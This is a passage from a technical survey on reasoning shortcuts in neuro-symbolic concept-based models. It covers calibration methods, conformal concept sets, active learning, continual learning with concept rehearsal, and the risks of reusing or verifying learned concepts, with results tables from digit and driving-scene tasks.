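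- The network has to restore the sampled vector after training hides some of its concepts.
- It has to predict the label from the partly hidden vector, using the same kind of sum as DeepProbLog.
- It gets a reward for high entropy, so that it samples many of the vectors that fit the label.

Van Krieken and colleagues prove that the exact version of this loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the labels. In practice, they approximate parts of it because sampling only vectors that fit the label is NP-hard in general. They found that the weights of the three parts are critical to performance. The system predicts a label by sampling several concept vectors, applying the rules to each and taking the most common result.

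The method can handle large problems. It learned the costs of 900 map cells from shortest paths and predicted 97.4% of the paths correctly, compared with 93.7% for the best competing method. But it needs either rules that compile into a manageable circuit or a label that splits into parts, such as the individual cells of a path.

### Results on digits and driving scenes

Van Krieken and colleagues compared their diffusion model with DeepProbLog and with a BEARS ensemble of DeepProbLog systems. They approximated the entropy reward in two ways, either over all concept vectors or only over those that fit the label. The scores are averages over ten runs, in percent. For BDD-OIA, the label and concept scores are F₁ scores, and for the digit tasks they are accuracies:

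| Task | System | Labels | Concepts | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98 | 43 | 69 |
| | BEARS | 99 | 43 | 37 |
| | diffusion, all vectors | 99 | 79 | 38 |
| | diffusion, fitting vectors | 99 | 71 | 5 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 71 | 0.4 | 81 |
| | BEARS | 92 | 0.5 | 29 |
| | diffusion, all vectors | 98 | 0.4 | 21 |
| | diffusion, fitting vectors | 98 | 20 | 3 |
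| BDD-OIA | DeepProbLog | 64 | 10 | 39 |
| | BEARS | 61 | 19 | 16 |
| | diffusion, all vectors | 62 | 19 | 19 |

BEARS cuts the calibration error by roughly half or more on all three tasks, but on the digit tasks it does not make the concepts more accurate. This is expected, since a mixture adds no information about which map is the intended one. The diffusion model's concept accuracy on MNIST-Half is more surprising. Choosing at random among the three readings that fit the labels would give about 62%, so the model somehow selects the intended one more often than chance. Its large advantage in calibration depends on restricting the entropy reward to vectors that fit the label, which requires a compiled circuit.

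The absolute errors need some caution. DeepProbLog gets 43% of the concepts right on MNIST-Half, so overconfidence can account for an error of at most 57, not 69. On BDD-OIA, the BEARS paper reports a drop from 84 to 58, not from 39 to 16 as shown here. It is therefore safer to compare errors within one table than between papers.

Awareness also doesn't fix predictions for combinations missing from the training data. The better-calibrated diffusion model predicted only 28% of the sums correctly on the digit pairs missing from MNIST-Half's training data.

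### Sets that contain the true concepts

Another way to express uncertainty is to output a set of possible answers. *Conformal prediction* builds sets that contain the true answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%, however poor the network is. It needs a *calibration set* of examples with known answers. Each example gets a score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true answer. With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th smallest score. For a new input, the set contains every answer whose score does not exceed the threshold.

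*Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) applies this to concepts and labels together. Its method, COCOCO, builds a set of labels and a set of concept vectors, then uses the rules to shorten both, which takes only one pass. Suppose the label set for two digits is {9, 10}, and the concept set allows a 3 or a 4 on the left and a 5 or a 6 on the right. COCOCO removes the pair 3 and 5 because its sum is 8. It would also remove any label that no pair in the concept set could produce.

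If the label set misses the truth with probability at most α and the concept set with probability at most β, each shortened set still contains the truth with probability at least

1 − α − β

With two targets of 90%, the guarantee is therefore 80%. It assumes that the rules link the true concepts to the true label, and weakens when they don't. On a photo dataset where dogs have the same listed attributes as horses, and cars the same as trucks, the true concepts determine the label only 80% of the time. The guarantee for the label set falls to 0.9 · 0.8 − 0.1 = 62%, although the measured figure was 89%.

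The test on MNIST-EvenOdd shows that a valid set may provide little information. Without the final step, the concept sets contained all 100 digit pairs, because a system with a shortcut gives the true digits almost no probability and the threshold must be loose enough to include every pair. COCOCO reduced the sets to an average of 12.1 pairs, which contained the true pair 90% of the time. But the label sets contained an average of 1.55 sums, and a training sum allows eight digit pairs on average, so listing every pair for those sums would give about 12.4 pairs. The reduced sets were therefore little more than lists of all the pairs with a plausible sum, which correctly reflects that the network had learned almost nothing about the digits.

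The guarantee also requires calibration data with concept labels, drawn from the same source as the new inputs. Bortolotti and colleagues set aside a fifth of the test data for this. A developer who has such labels can measure concept accuracy directly and discover the shortcut, or use some of the labels for training. The guarantee holds only on average over all inputs, so if 1% of images show a pedestrian, the sets could omit the pedestrian every time and still meet a 90% target.

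Conformal sets are more informative when the concepts are fairly good. For chest X-rays, when concept labels were used in training, COCOCO reduced the average concept set from 5.3 to 2.9 symptom combinations. A variant lets users limit the size of the sets instead of choosing the coverage. When the sets were limited to two labels and five symptom combinations, the concept sets contained the true combination 89% of the time, and the guaranteed average was 77%. For tasks with many concepts, such as BDD-OIA, listing all the combinations becomes a bottleneck.

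### Choosing which concepts to label

Uncertainty can also guide annotation. In *active learning*, the system repeatedly selects the examples with the most uncertain predictions for a person to label. Marconato and colleagues tried this on the Kandinsky task, starting with labels for ten red squares. In each round, they computed the entropy of the predicted shape and colour for every object and labelled the ten objects with the highest values.

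When objects were chosen for labelling by their entropy under BEARS, concept accuracy rose above 90% after 50 queries. With entropy from an ordinary DeepProbLog system, it levelled off at around 75%, no better than with randomly chosen objects. A system that assigns high confidence to its shortcut has low entropy on exactly the objects whose labels would reveal the shortcut, so those objects are unlikely to be chosen. Neither of the other two strategies reached 90% in the experiment, so we don't know how many more labels they would have needed.

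The result is less impressive next to the prototype method described earlier, which achieved concept scores of 90 to 94 on a Kandinsky task with only nine labelled images. Those images covered all the shapes and colours, whereas the active learner began with a single kind of object. Labelling one example of every value first is probably better when a developer knows the values and can find an example of each. Uncertainty is more useful for choosing what to label later, or for scenes in which one example is a poor guide to the next.

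### When independently trained models agree

A developer can look for undetermined concepts by training several ordinary networks from different random starting points and comparing their concepts. If two networks fit the labels but assign different concepts to the same image, at least one of them must be wrong. Agreement between the networks is much weaker evidence that their concepts are right.

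On the XOR task, each run has a roughly even chance of swapping the digits. Five independent runs therefore all learn the same map about once in 16 attempts, and in half of those cases that map is the swap. More runs would make such a coincidence unlikely, but only if training is not strongly biased toward one of the maps that fit the labels. If training produces the same wrong map 95% of the time, five runs all learn it 77% of the time. Such a bias occurs on MNIST-EvenOdd, where none of the 20 runs discussed earlier learned the correct reading of either group of digits.

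Marconato and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles of this kind, whose members were trained to differ but not specifically in their concepts, were almost as overconfident as a single network. On MNIST-Half with Logic Tensor Networks, the calibration error was 69 for the ensemble, 70 for a single network and 36 for BEARS. On BDD-OIA, it was 79 for the ensemble, 84 for a single network and 58 for BEARS.

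BEARS can still miss the intended map, because it trains only a few members and rewards them for differing from each other rather than for learning the correct concepts. On MNIST-EvenOdd with the Semantic Loss, its concept accuracy was about 1%, so the ensemble almost never gave the true digit the highest probability.

For a small task, a developer can replace the ensemble with an exhaustive search. The solver from *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* lists all the fitting maps, so the developer can see which digits they map differently. For MNIST-Half, these are 2, 3 and 4, if the search includes maps that merge digits. When there are too many maps to list, as in BDD-OIA, a developer needs some labelled images to check whether the concepts the networks agree on are correct.

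## What a learned concept space can be trusted for

The same shortcut can be harmless for one use and dangerous for another. A passenger may care only whether the car stops when it should, but an engineer who reads the car's explanations, or reuses its pedestrian detector in another vehicle, also relies on the concepts being correct.

### Label accuracy and compliance with the rules

In their 2026 overview, Marconato and colleagues argue that shortcuts do not affect the accuracy of a system's labels or their compliance with the rules. The labels stay accurate by definition, as long as the new data resemble the training data. For example, a network that reads a 4 and a 5 as a 3 and a 6 still gives the correct sum, which is enough for someone who only needs the sums of familiar digit pairs.

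DeepProbLog guarantees compliance only with respect to its predicted concepts, because it never outputs a label that contradicts them. The overview concludes that compliance does not depend on what those concepts are, but traffic law applies to real pedestrians. The network described earlier, trained without examples of a pedestrian and a red light together, predicts "neither" when both are present. The car then drives through the red light towards the pedestrian, although its decision complies with the rule as applied to the predicted concepts.

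Rules that mention only labels are safer. One rule in BDD-OIA forbids "stop" and "move forward" at the same time. These labels are the car's actual decisions, so a system that enforces this rule never outputs both, whatever its concepts mean. A network trained with the Semantic Loss may still output both.

### Explanations and corrections by hand

When a car with swapped concepts stops for a pedestrian, its explanation is that there is a red light. This correctly describes the computation, because the output named "red light" was on and the rule required a stop, but it is wrong about what was on the street. If the car brakes too late for a pedestrian, engineers who trust the explanation may spend their time improving traffic light detection.

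Ordinary neural networks can have a similar problem. Bortolotti and colleagues point out that a single filter in an image network may respond to both pedestrians and red lights. Naming the filter after only one of them then makes an explanation misleading.

Explanations also let people correct a system. When a person changes a wrong concept, the inference layer recomputes the label. If the network has learned a shortcut, such a correction can make a right label wrong. Suppose the swapped network outputs "red light, no pedestrian" for a pedestrian at a green light. A passenger notices that there is no red light and switches that concept off. Both concepts are now off, so the car goes even though the pedestrian is there.

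When a shortcut in digit addition misreads both digits but still gets the right sum, correcting only one of them makes the sum wrong. For example, if the network reads a 4 and a 5 as 3 and 6, the errors cancel and the sum is still 9. Correcting only the first digit changes the sum to 10.

Correcting every concept always gives the right label if the rules are fixed and correct, but a person then has to identify all the concepts, which was the network's job. If the system has learned its rules, the label may still be wrong after every concept is corrected. In the earlier example, the learned rules for odd sums did about as well as guessing when researchers gave them the true digits.

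Before letting anyone correct a system's concepts, developers can test whether it depends on concept errors that cancel out. On a set of labelled examples, they can replace one predicted concept at a time with its true value and recompute the task label. If accuracy falls clearly, the system probably depends on such errors.

### Reuse under a new rule

Suppose a developer takes a concept extractor trained under one rule and gives it a new rule, β′. If its concept remapping is α, the new system gives the right labels exactly when

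β′(α(g)) = β′(g)

for every combination of true concepts g that it will meet. The old rule does not appear in this condition, so good performance under the old rule is no guarantee.

The autonomous ambulance shows how this can go wrong. In an emergency it must stop for pedestrians and may ignore red lights:

| True concepts | Correct action | Action with swapped concepts | Action if every "stop" scene becomes "red light only" |
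|---|---|---|---|
| neither | go | go | go |
| red light only | go | stop | go |
| pedestrian only | stop | go | go |
| both | stop | stop | go |

With the swap, the ambulance waits at red lights and drives on when there is a pedestrian but no red light, while with the collapse it drives on every time.

Marconato and colleagues introduced the ambulance in 2023 as an illustration, without an experiment. Bortolotti and colleagues tested the idea a year later on SDD-OIA, their computer-generated traffic scenes. They added an "emergency" variable that switches between the original rules and alternative ones for stopping and turning. These are the average F₁ scores over ten runs, in percent:

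| System | Concepts | Actions, original rules | Actions, ambulance rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 49 | 80 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 46 | 82 | 72 |
| concept bottleneck model | 61 | 60 | 45 |
| ordinary neural network | 44 | 93 | 47 |
| network built on CLIP | 43 | 90 | 81 |

Every system got worse, but the experiment does not show how much of the loss comes from bad concepts. That would require testing a system with the correct concepts on the same scenes and rules. Concept scores do not predict the losses. DeepProbLog lost 18 points and Logic Tensor Networks lost 10, although their concept scores were almost equal, and the CLIP network lost the least despite having the lowest concept score. Only DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks have explicit rules that a developer can replace, so the results for the other three systems provide little evidence about reusing concepts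 under a new rule.

Similar problems can arise in reinforcement learning. Suppose an agent sees images of a room and earns a reward once it has collected a key and a coin, in either order. A network turns the images into the events "key" and "coin", and fixed rules track which events have happened. If the network swaps the two events, the rules still predict every reward correctly. But a second task might end the episode if the agent takes the coin before the key. An agent that follows the new rules with the old network will go for the coin first and fail. If the second task were instead to collect either item, the swap would do no harm.

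### Learning one task after another

In *continual learning*, a system learns a sequence of tasks and can store only a small part of the earlier data. Training on a new task can make it forget the old ones. With a shortcut, a wrong concept from one task can also distort the next. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues describe a car with swapped concepts that later learns a rule about stop signs. It may then treat stop signs and red lights as the same concept.

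*Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* tested this with DeepProbLog on two sequences of tasks:

- In the digit sequence, the system first learned the four even sums 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6 and 4 + 8, and then all sums of odd digits. The final test used new combinations, mostly an even digit with an odd one.
- In the object sequence, based on CLE4EVR, the system had to say whether two objects had the same shape, the same colour, both or neither. Each of the five tasks introduced two new shapes and two new colours. The final test combined objects from different tasks.

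The paper's remedy is *concept rehearsal*, in a method called COOL. COOL stores some old examples together with the concept probabilities q(c | x) that the network gave them at the time. While the network learns a new task, COOL adds this loss for each stored example:

λ₁ · KL( p(c | x) ‖ q(c | x) ) − λ₂ · log p(y | x)

The first term keeps the concepts close to their earlier values, and the second keeps the old labels correct. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. The researchers compared COOL with DER (dark experience replay), a strong existing method that rehearses only the system's label predictions. The table shows accuracy in percent after the last task. "Familiar data" means test examples from all the tasks in the sequence:

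| Sequence | Examples with concept labels | Method | Labels, familiar data | Concepts, familiar data | Labels, new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | none | DER | 41 | 20 | 8 |
| | | COOL | 39 | 24 | 5 |
| | 1% | DER | 76 | 49 | 7 |
| | | COOL | 68 | 78 | 53 |
| Objects | none | DER | 78 | 8 | 28 |
| | | COOL | 71 | 9 | 26 |
| | 1% | DER | 73 | 19 | 25 |
| | | COOL | 83 | 86 | 91 |

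For the digits, 1% is about 30 labelled examples per task, and for the objects it is 12. Without these labels, COOL does no better than DER on new combinations, because it preserves concepts whether they are right or wrong.

A consistent misreading of the even digits explains DER's 7% accuracy on new digit combinations. The paper reports that networks trained with replay methods often read 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 as 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, perhaps because a handwritten 4 resembles a 9. All four even sums still come out right. The network reads the odd digits correctly because their sums allow no other values, so it gets half of the digits right. But when it adds an even digit to an odd one, the sum is always off by five. Among the new pairs, it gets only 0 + 8 and 2 + 6 right. These make up about 6% of the new pairs if all are equally common, close to the measured 7%.

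The object results are consistent with a collapse in which the network uses the same two colour values and the same two shape values in every task. Two objects from different tasks would then appear to differ in colour and in shape each about half the time. Every pair in the final test differs in both, so the network would be right about a quarter of the time. DER scored 25% with concept labels and 28% without. Its concept accuracy of 19% with labels suggests that it had kept the right concepts only for the last of the five tasks.

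More concept labels did not help DER. With labels on 10% of the examples, it scored 7% on new digit combinations and 26% on new object combinations. It learned good concepts from each task's labels, but training on the next task overwrote them.

The paper also proves why stable concepts protect old tasks. Suppose the old and new networks both give every correct label a probability above zero. After t tasks, the average loss is then at most

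(1/t) · L_new + ((t − 1)/t) · ( L_old + γ · Σ_x ‖p_new(c | x) − p_old(c | x)‖₁ )

L_new is the new network's loss on the current task, and L_old is the old network's loss on the earlier tasks. The sum measures how much the concept probabilities have changed over the examples, and γ is a constant. The bound holds for any rules, even if they differ from task to task. It limits forgetting but does not require the concepts to be correct.

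When the labels do determine the concepts, reuse can work without concept labels. The paper tested this with digit addition split into nine tasks, each with only two possible sums. DeepProbLog with COOL reached 85% accuracy on the digits and 72% on the sums. Two readings that are each right 85% of the time would both be right 72% of the time, so the fixed rules introduced no further errors. A concept bottleneck model with COOL and 10% concept labels read 78% of the digits correctly, which should give about 61% accuracy on the sums, but it reached only 38%. The researchers attribute such gaps to the model's learned label layer, which forgets how to add. Fixed rules cannot be forgotten, so they are an advantage even when the concepts are good.

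### Formal verification

*Formal verification* uses automated reasoning to prove that a network has a property for every possible input. In neuro-symbolic verification, the property refers to concepts, as in "the car always stops when there is a pedestrian on the road". A computer has no definition of "pedestrian" in terms of raw pixels, so a trained concept extractor provides one. Marconato and colleagues note in the overview that a third party may supply this extractor, and that wrong concepts change the meaning of the property.

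The proof may be empty if the car's own extractor defines "pedestrian". "Whenever the pedestrian concept is on, the car stops" follows from the driving rule alone, so it is true of the intended network, the swapped one, and even a network that never turns the pedestrian concept on.

If a separate extractor supplies the concept definitions used in verification, a shortcut in that extractor can reverse the verdict. Suppose engineers want to verify that an ambulance stops for pedestrians in an emergency, but the extractor has swapped pedestrians and red lights. The proof checks whether the ambulance stops at red lights instead. An ambulance that correctly stops for pedestrians and drives through red lights fails, while one that stops at red lights but ignores pedestrians passes.

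Measuring the extractor's accuracy makes such a proof more useful. If the extractor recognises 95% of pedestrians, a proof based on its pedestrian concept covers those 95% but not the rest. The overall guarantee is therefore statistical, and only as reliable as the sample of labelled images used to estimate the 95%.

### Is a renamed concept really wrong?

One could object that names are conventions. If a network consistently activates its "red light" output for pedestrians, it has learned to recognise pedestrians, and the programmer has given the output the wrong name. An engineer can change the name, so it may seem odd to call the network's concept an error.

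This is right for some tasks. In CLE4EVR, swapping the names of colours never changes whether two objects match, even in new combinations of objects. A system that learns its rules can also adapt them to the names its network uses.

But any renaming α that changes some combination g will give a wrong label under some rule. One such rule gives the label 1 to g and 0 to everything else. When g occurs, the system reports α(g) and outputs 0 instead of 1. Conversely, *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* points out that a network that always predicts the true concepts gives correct labels in every task with correct rules. For any other network, we have to know which rules it will be used with before we can trust its labels.

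The objection also fails when a person writes a rule or reads an explanation using the ordinary meanings of the words. For example, the ambulance's programmer uses "pedestrian" in a rule to mean a pedestrian. An engineer can add a translation between the rule and the network, but needs some labelled images to work it out.

The objection also does not apply to a collapse, because no translation can separate values that the network has merged. Matching tasks rule out merging only if the data show a mismatch for every pair of values. Ten shapes form 45 pairs, but the five tasks in the object sequence contain only five of them, one per task.

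A harmless renaming can also turn into a collapse when the system learns new concepts. After training on the four even sums, a network that reads 0 as 5 has only renamed a digit. Once it learns the odd digits, it gives real 5s the same name, and no translation can then tell 0s from 5s.

### Evidence to ask for

If a user needs only labels, and the new data resemble the training data, label accuracy on held-out examples is enough. For any other use, they should ask for evidence about each concept they rely on.

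A certificate that only the intended map fits the task is the strongest evidence available without concept labels. It must cover maps that merge values, and its assumptions must match the actual network. The trained system must also fit nearly all the labels, because the certificate does not apply otherwise. Many tasks will fail this test because other maps also fit. For BDD-OIA, the counting formula that Marconato and colleagues used in 2023 gives about 10⁹⁰³ fitting maps, even though they treated the concepts for driving ahead, turning left and turning right separately.

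Without a certificate, the user needs a sample of concept labels. A few labels per value can reveal a consistent swap, but showing that errors are rare takes more labels. If the network detects the pedestrian in all n sampled images that contain one, we can be 95% confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 images that contain a pedestrian.

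Random sampling is a poor way to find those images. Marconato and colleagues list only 163 frames annotated with a person in BDD-OIA, which has more than 16,000 training frames. A random sample of 500 frames would contain about five of them at most. Even if the network recognised the person in all 163, this would only show that it misses the person in fewer than about 2% of such frames. Testers should therefore search for rare concepts deliberately, and also check a sample of the images for which the network outputs "pedestrian" to find out what else triggers that output.

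Tests on new combinations are often easier to run because they need only task labels. In the digit sequence with 1% concept labels, a developer who looked only at label accuracy on familiar data would have chosen DER over COOL, although DER did far worse on new combinations. But new combinations alone cannot reveal every shortcut. A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights, and red lights with pedestrians, still stops correctly when both appear together. To expose the swap, the tester needs a rule that treats the two concepts differently, such as the ambulance rule.

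Developers should repeat the concept checks whenever they retrain the network, even if the new task is unrelated to the old concepts. In the object sequence, DER had labelled examples in every task and still ended with about four fifths of its concepts wrong.
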